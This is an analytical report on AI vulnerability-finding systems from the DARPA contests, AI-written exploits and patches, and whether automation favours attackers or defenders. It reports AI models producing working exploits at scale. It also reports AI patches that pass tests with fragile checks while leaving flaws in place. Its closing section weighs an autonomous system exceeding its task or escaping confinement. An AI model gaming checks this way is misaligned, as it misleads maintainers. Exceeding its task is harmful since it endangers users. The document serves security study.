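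Zhang and colleagues wanted to separate the difficulty of the flaws from the systems' breakdowns, so they tested basic techniques on the contest's 63 planted flaws. They ran an ordinary fuzzer three times, on 16 processor cores and for up to six hours per harness. The three runs together found 34 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java.

Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Together they found 22 different ones, 15 of them in challenges that supplied a proposed code change. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of this advantage. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had little besides basic fuzzing and language models, yet each found several flaws that fuzzing alone did not. Atlantis and BugBuster had conventional tools for steering a fuzzer towards changed code, but those tools led to no unique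 finds in these challenges.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two patching agents, running each three times per flaw. MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code and writes a patch, correctly patched 31 flaws for $222 in model fees, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, correctly patched 33 for $120. The researchers conclude that a system that reliably applied these basic techniques could have finished in the top three.

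This estimate depends on what "reliably" means. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses known to contain a flaw, while a contestant had to divide its resources among as many as 55 harnesses in one project. The researchers also gave the patching agents the organisers' own proofs. Much of what the finalists missed involved work that this setup avoided. For example, one flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each proof a single time rejected a valid one. Another project had five overflows on different lines of the same function, and some systems counted them as one.

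Experts reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). Some patches put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop instead of fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

The best-performing finalists seem to have done better, with 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Buttercup's counted as incorrect. The comparison may not be exact, because these figures come from the contest's submission statistics. Zhang and colleagues think Artiphishell's perfect record probably reflects its strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched, and do not take it as evidence that the system had solved the problem.

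### How hard the flaws were

In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called the flaws that the organisers had planted in curl "rather straight forward". He thought future contests should be harder, but noted that flaws in other projects might have been better hidden. The organisers had made some flaws easy on purpose. According to their notes, most of the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and one other project were there to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

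But no system found the two cryptographic flaws among the six planted in curl. A flaw can be obvious in the code and still be hard to trigger. Stenberg suspected that the problem was instead the number of other possible flaws that such tools report. ZeroPath, an AI code scanner, had recently listed more than 600 potential issues in curl.

The seven systems also found zero-days, flaws that nobody had planted and that the software's maintainers did not yet know about. Zhang and colleagues count 25 across ten projects. Every team found at least one, and the systems patched 12 of them. AIxCC had announced 18 in August 2025. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, later reported that the security firm Ada Logics had reproduced and confirmed 27 issues. The counts probably differ because AIxCC published its figure soon after the contest, before the later rounds of testing, and because it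 is not always clear whether two crashes are separate flaws.

Finding these flaws is better evidence of practical value than finding the planted ones, because no organiser had made sure these could be found. However, the systems still relied on DARPA's harnesses.

### From contest entry to company

Zhang and colleagues doubt that the finalists' systems, in their current form, suit ordinary developers. Each system ran on a cluster of cloud machines in the contest, but a small software team needs a cheap one that runs on a single computer. Wil Gibbs, who spent two years on Shellphish's AIxCC team, is now chief executive of a startup named Artiphishell. Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder* reports that Gibbs has $1.5 million to turn the research into a product for businesses.

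## Whether autonomous hacking favours attackers or defenders

Attackers and defenders both need to know where a program's flaws are, so a tool that finds them is dual-use. An attacker then writes an exploit and gets it to a target, while a defender writes a patch, tests it and gets users to install it.

Mechanical Phish was openly dual-use, because the CGC rewarded working exploits. Artiphishell looks more like a purely defensive tool, because AIxCC gave no points for exploits and its proofs only had to trigger a fault. But a crashing input can also be the starting point for an exploit, as it was for Rex in Mechanical Phish. Turning crashes into exploits was a serious obstacle in 2016, when Mechanical Phish exploited fewer than half of the programs in which it had found promising crashes.

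The obstacle has since become much smaller. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, a newer model, it got 181 working exploits and partial control of the processor in 29 more cases. (Mozilla had already patched the flaws.)

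Defenders write exploits too. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a system that finds and confirms flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them, and drafts patches. One run, which cost $1.2 million in model fees, produced patches for 948 flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a computer. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents built a working exploit for every one of them, at about $1,280 per flaw. Such an exploit helps convince a maintainer that a flaw is real and serious, but it would be just as useful to a criminal. Attackers and defenders now do most of the same work until one side delivers the exploit and the other distributes the patch.

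### Publishing the systems

On the day of the CGC final, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned that an attacker might create, "perhaps even accidentally", a worm that finds new flaws as it spreads. Automatic patching would not stop it, because many connected devices have no way to receive updates. EFF also argued that skilled attackers don't bother with an unpopular model of thermostat, because attacking it takes days or weeks and yields few victims. A tool that could break into any software it encountered would remove that protection.

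Nate Cardozo, Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula, who wrote the EFF post according to Nextgov's *A word of caution for DARPA's cyber challenge champ* (2016), did not want the research to stop. They proposed precautions in proportion to the risk, from disk encryption to machines with no network connection, and a meeting modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where geneticists discussed the safety of their experiments. Eckersley asked in a post on Slashdot's *'Mayhem' Wins $2M In DARPA's AI Hacking Contest, Draws EFF Scrutiny* whether such research needed a safety protocol. EFF thought the CGC itself probably needed no extra precautions yet, since the machines could attack only programs written for DECREE.

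Nextgov reported the warning alongside a DARPA statement celebrating the final, but quoted no reply to the warning. DARPA's Mike Walker agreed with EFF about the machines' limits, though he was making a different point. He told the audience that the prototypes needed a huge amount of engineering before they could protect real networks, according to the Defense Department's *DARPA* article on the event.

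EFF suggested that researchers ask how easily someone could repurpose a tool for attacks, which systems it targets and whether their owners can patch them. The two Shellphish systems raise opposite concerns. Mechanical Phish wrote exploits and did not need a program's source code, but its targets were artificial. Artiphishell writes no exploits and needs both source code and a harness, but it works on software that people use every day. EFF had said that designers should plan for the risks when such systems move to commonplace software.

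Team Shellphish said they released Mechanical Phish mainly because they had built it on other people's free software and wanted to give something back, and because they hoped others would learn from it and improve it. Their explanation did not discuss misuse. They also published Rex as a separate tool that people could use outside the contest, along with software for building more complex exploits. This meant anyone could use the attacking half of the system without the patcher.

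Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that people could adapt the AIxCC systems to write exploits, use the researchers' survey of techniques to build attack tools, or turn crashing inputs from the contest against unpatched software. They defend publishing their work by arguing that the systems repair flaws as well as find them, so defenders can act faster than attackers. That defence is weaker because attackers can use the systems without running the repair component.

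The organisers' handling of the zero-days is more reassuring. Although the method is public, they report each flaw privately to the software's maintainers and withhold the details, including the inputs that would do immediate harm, until a fix is out or 90 days have passed.

There is some evidence that the contest's systems have been beneficial. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that FuzzingBrain has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. The team behind BugBuster has found 22 in the Linux kernel, related components and other software, and Team Atlanta has found 25 in 16 projects. Woeste lists none for Artiphishell. However, the teams found these vulnerabilities themselves and could have done so without publishing their code. Publishing it lets other people run and improve the systems, and OpenSSF now hosts two projects from the contest for that purpose.

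Publishing Artiphishell in 2025 probably gave attackers little that they could not soon get more easily elsewhere, because the system is hard to run and general models have improved quickly at the same work. The case for publishing a tool like Rex would have been weaker than the case for Artiphishell if Rex had worked on ordinary software at the time.

### When more searching helps the defence

Walker's original argument for the CGC was about speed. In MIT Technology Review's *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker*, he said that attackers who found a new flaw in common software could typically exploit it for a year before anyone fixed it. He wanted to cut that to minutes or seconds. For automation to favour defenders in this way, four things need to be true:

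1. Defenders have tools as good as the attackers'.
2. Defenders search first.
3. Their patches are right.
4. The patches reach users before attackers strike.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens when both attackers and defenders invest more. In their simple model of attacks through undiscovered flaws, growing investment favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high enough. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) attributes this to the fact that an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but a program that does not change has a finite number of flaws. The two sides mostly find different flaws when both search a little, but if both search exhaustively, the defender finds nearly everything the attacker does.

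A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side, searching independently, has probability p of finding any one of them. A patch works, and arrives in time, with probability r. The attacker can use a flaw that they have found and the defender has not successfully patched, so the chance of having at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − p(1 − pr))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance if every patch works | Attacker's chance if one patch in five fails |
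|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

As tools improve, both sides move down the table. If every patch works, the attacker's chances rise at first and then fall sharply. If a fifth of the patches fail, the attacker's chances hardly fall, because an attacker who finds almost every flaw will also find those the patches failed to fix. Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders little unless they can also fix them reliably.

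### Access to the strongest models

AI companies have tried to give defenders better tools than attackers have. OpenAI's kernel search used a model it had not released. OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes that give approved security professionals fuller access to their models' hacking abilities. OpenAI said it aims to make such capability "available to defenders with appropriate access, governance, and human oversight" (The Hacker News, 2026).

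Restrictions like these can give a head start to the defenders the companies approve, but they leave out other defenders and do not bind other developers. TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot vet the people who use it.

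Well-connected defenders therefore have tools as good as most attackers', and sometimes better. The advantage is temporary, and its value depends on how many flaws they can fix before similar models spread.

### Who searches first

Developers have a natural advantage because they can examine new code before users receive it. Google does this for V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's Project Zero team, compares the two systems that check V8's new code. Fuzzilli, a specialised fuzzer, usually starts testing a change within a few hours. BigSleep, a language-model system, reviews changes once a day and writes a test case for any bug it finds.

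From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, by Groß's count, which included only reports that led to a fix. Fuzzilli had filed more reports classed as vulnerabilities (178, compared with 95 from BigSleep), but many reports were duplicates or needed no action.

About 25% of the vulnerabilities found by fuzzers and language models overlapped. The method behind that figure tends to miss matches, so Groß also ran experiments on flaws reported since 2023, which put the overlap at roughly 60%. Either way, each tool finds many flaws that the other does not, and a developer who runs only one leaves a good share of the flaws to an attacker with the other. Groß recommends using both.

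A defender's find hurts an attacker only if the attacker has, or would have found, the same flaw, so the overlap between their finds matters. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reported on a 2015 model, presented by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, in which attackers' and defenders' finds overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software. If the two sides search independently, those figures belong near the top of the table above, where more searching helps attackers. Groß's figures would be nearer the middle, where attackers do best, but both of his tools belong to the same defender, so his figures do not measure what attackers know.

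Old code gives developers no such head start. OpenAI's programme for defenders found a 23-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, which anyone could have found in that time. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that about a third of the 948 kernel flaws were already under public discussion. This suggests that other people are finding many of the same flaws, which makes each repair more valuable, but an attacker could also have read those discussions.

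Defenders also have to search repeatedly to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI found that stronger models discover more vulnerabilities, so each new model gives both sides a reason to search the same code again. New code also brings new flaws, so the theory's finite supply exists only in software that stays the same.

### Whether the patches work

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this directly at the password-manager company 1Password, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws in open-source software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. The flaws had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. The researchers varied the instructions and information the models received, and whether the models could test a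 patch and try again. They excluded attempts in which a model had looked up the official fix.

A patch counted as successful if it closed every known route to exploitation without wrongly changing what the software did. Both models had a low success rate. Some patches closed only part of the vulnerable paths. Others added fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place, or subtly changed the program's behaviour. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to alter behaviour, add flaws or hide existing ones than to fix the problem.

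That conclusion may be too broad. The researchers deliberately chose flaws with complicated official repairs, and ordinary flaws are often easier to fix. They also relied heavily on the two models to grade the patches, with people reviewing disagreements. Still, when experts checked patches from simpler agents on the AIxCC flaws, they also rejected more than a third of those that had passed every automatic test. Some of these patches only break a feature rather than leave a hole, so the failure rate in the example above is not a direct estimate. But a broken feature gives users a reason to reject the next security update.

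OpenAI's figure of 948 is the number of flaws for which its system generated a patch, and maintainers still have to judge whether those patches are correct. Maintainers do seem to be accepting a lot of AI-written work. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that Torvalds, who leads Linux development, credited such fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel.

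Skilled review makes this possible, but it is scarce. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which engineers from Trail of Bits check every reported flaw before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the evidence, remove duplicates and reassess severity, because the models still produce many false positives. Mierczuk and colleagues used two patches from this programme as a case study of the limits of AI-written repairs, so expert involvement may not catch every problem.

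### From the patch to the user

Maintainers do not always fix a flaw soon after it is found. Of FuzzingBrain's 62 later finds, they had confirmed 43 and patched 36 when Woeste wrote. Of Team Atlanta's 25, they had fixed nine and confirmed eight more, with repairs under way. Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects had already found one of the real flaws that surfaced in the AIxCC final, but the affected project had not fixed it. Some other reports described behaviour that maintainers did not consider a security problem, and sorting these out takes time away from the serious ones.

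Publishing even a correct patch creates a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. LinuxSecurity describes K-Repro, a research project that gave AI agents the public patches for 100 kernel flaws known to be exploitable and asked them to reproduce the flaws. The agents could do parts of the work that had previously required experienced researchers. As this work gets easier, users have less time to install an update safely.

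Defenders also have more updates to install. TechSpot reports that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Each fix protects people who install it promptly, but it may also help attackers target those who don't.

Updating can also disrupt services. CGC machines lost points for downtime whenever they patched, and a real organisation may have to take a service offline or risk an update that breaks something it relies on.

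*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is concerned with organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, and they have the most to lose. A hospital that cannot take a machine out of service to patch it remains vulnerable, while its attackers can use the latest models straight away. Owners of the devices EFF describes, which cannot be patched at all, are even worse off.

Aspen Digital looked in 2026 for reductions in threats, vulnerabilities and the harm from attacks, and suggested that defenders may be gaining momentum, especially in software security. That fits the evidence from Chrome and Linux, where developers have strong tools and experts to check the results. Automation probably favours defenders of software like this, whose updates install quickly. It probably favours attackers where patches are late or impossible, and after a new model exposes many old flaws, until maintainers fix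 them.

### Misuse and unintended action

Attackers could misuse an autonomous system, but it might also cause harm that nobody asked for. In 2016, EFF asked what would happen if a hostile state obtained a tool's source code, and what would happen if the tool escaped onto the internet. Vetting users helps against misuse, but it doesn't stop a system from going beyond its task while working for an approved user. That risk calls for limits on what the system can reach and for someone able to stop it.

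The DARPA contests did not test whether a system would stay within its task, because the organisers chose the targets and confined the systems to them. Neither Mechanical Phish nor Artiphishell had much opportunity to attack anything else, so their good behaviour is evidence that the confinement worked, but little evidence of what they would have done without it.
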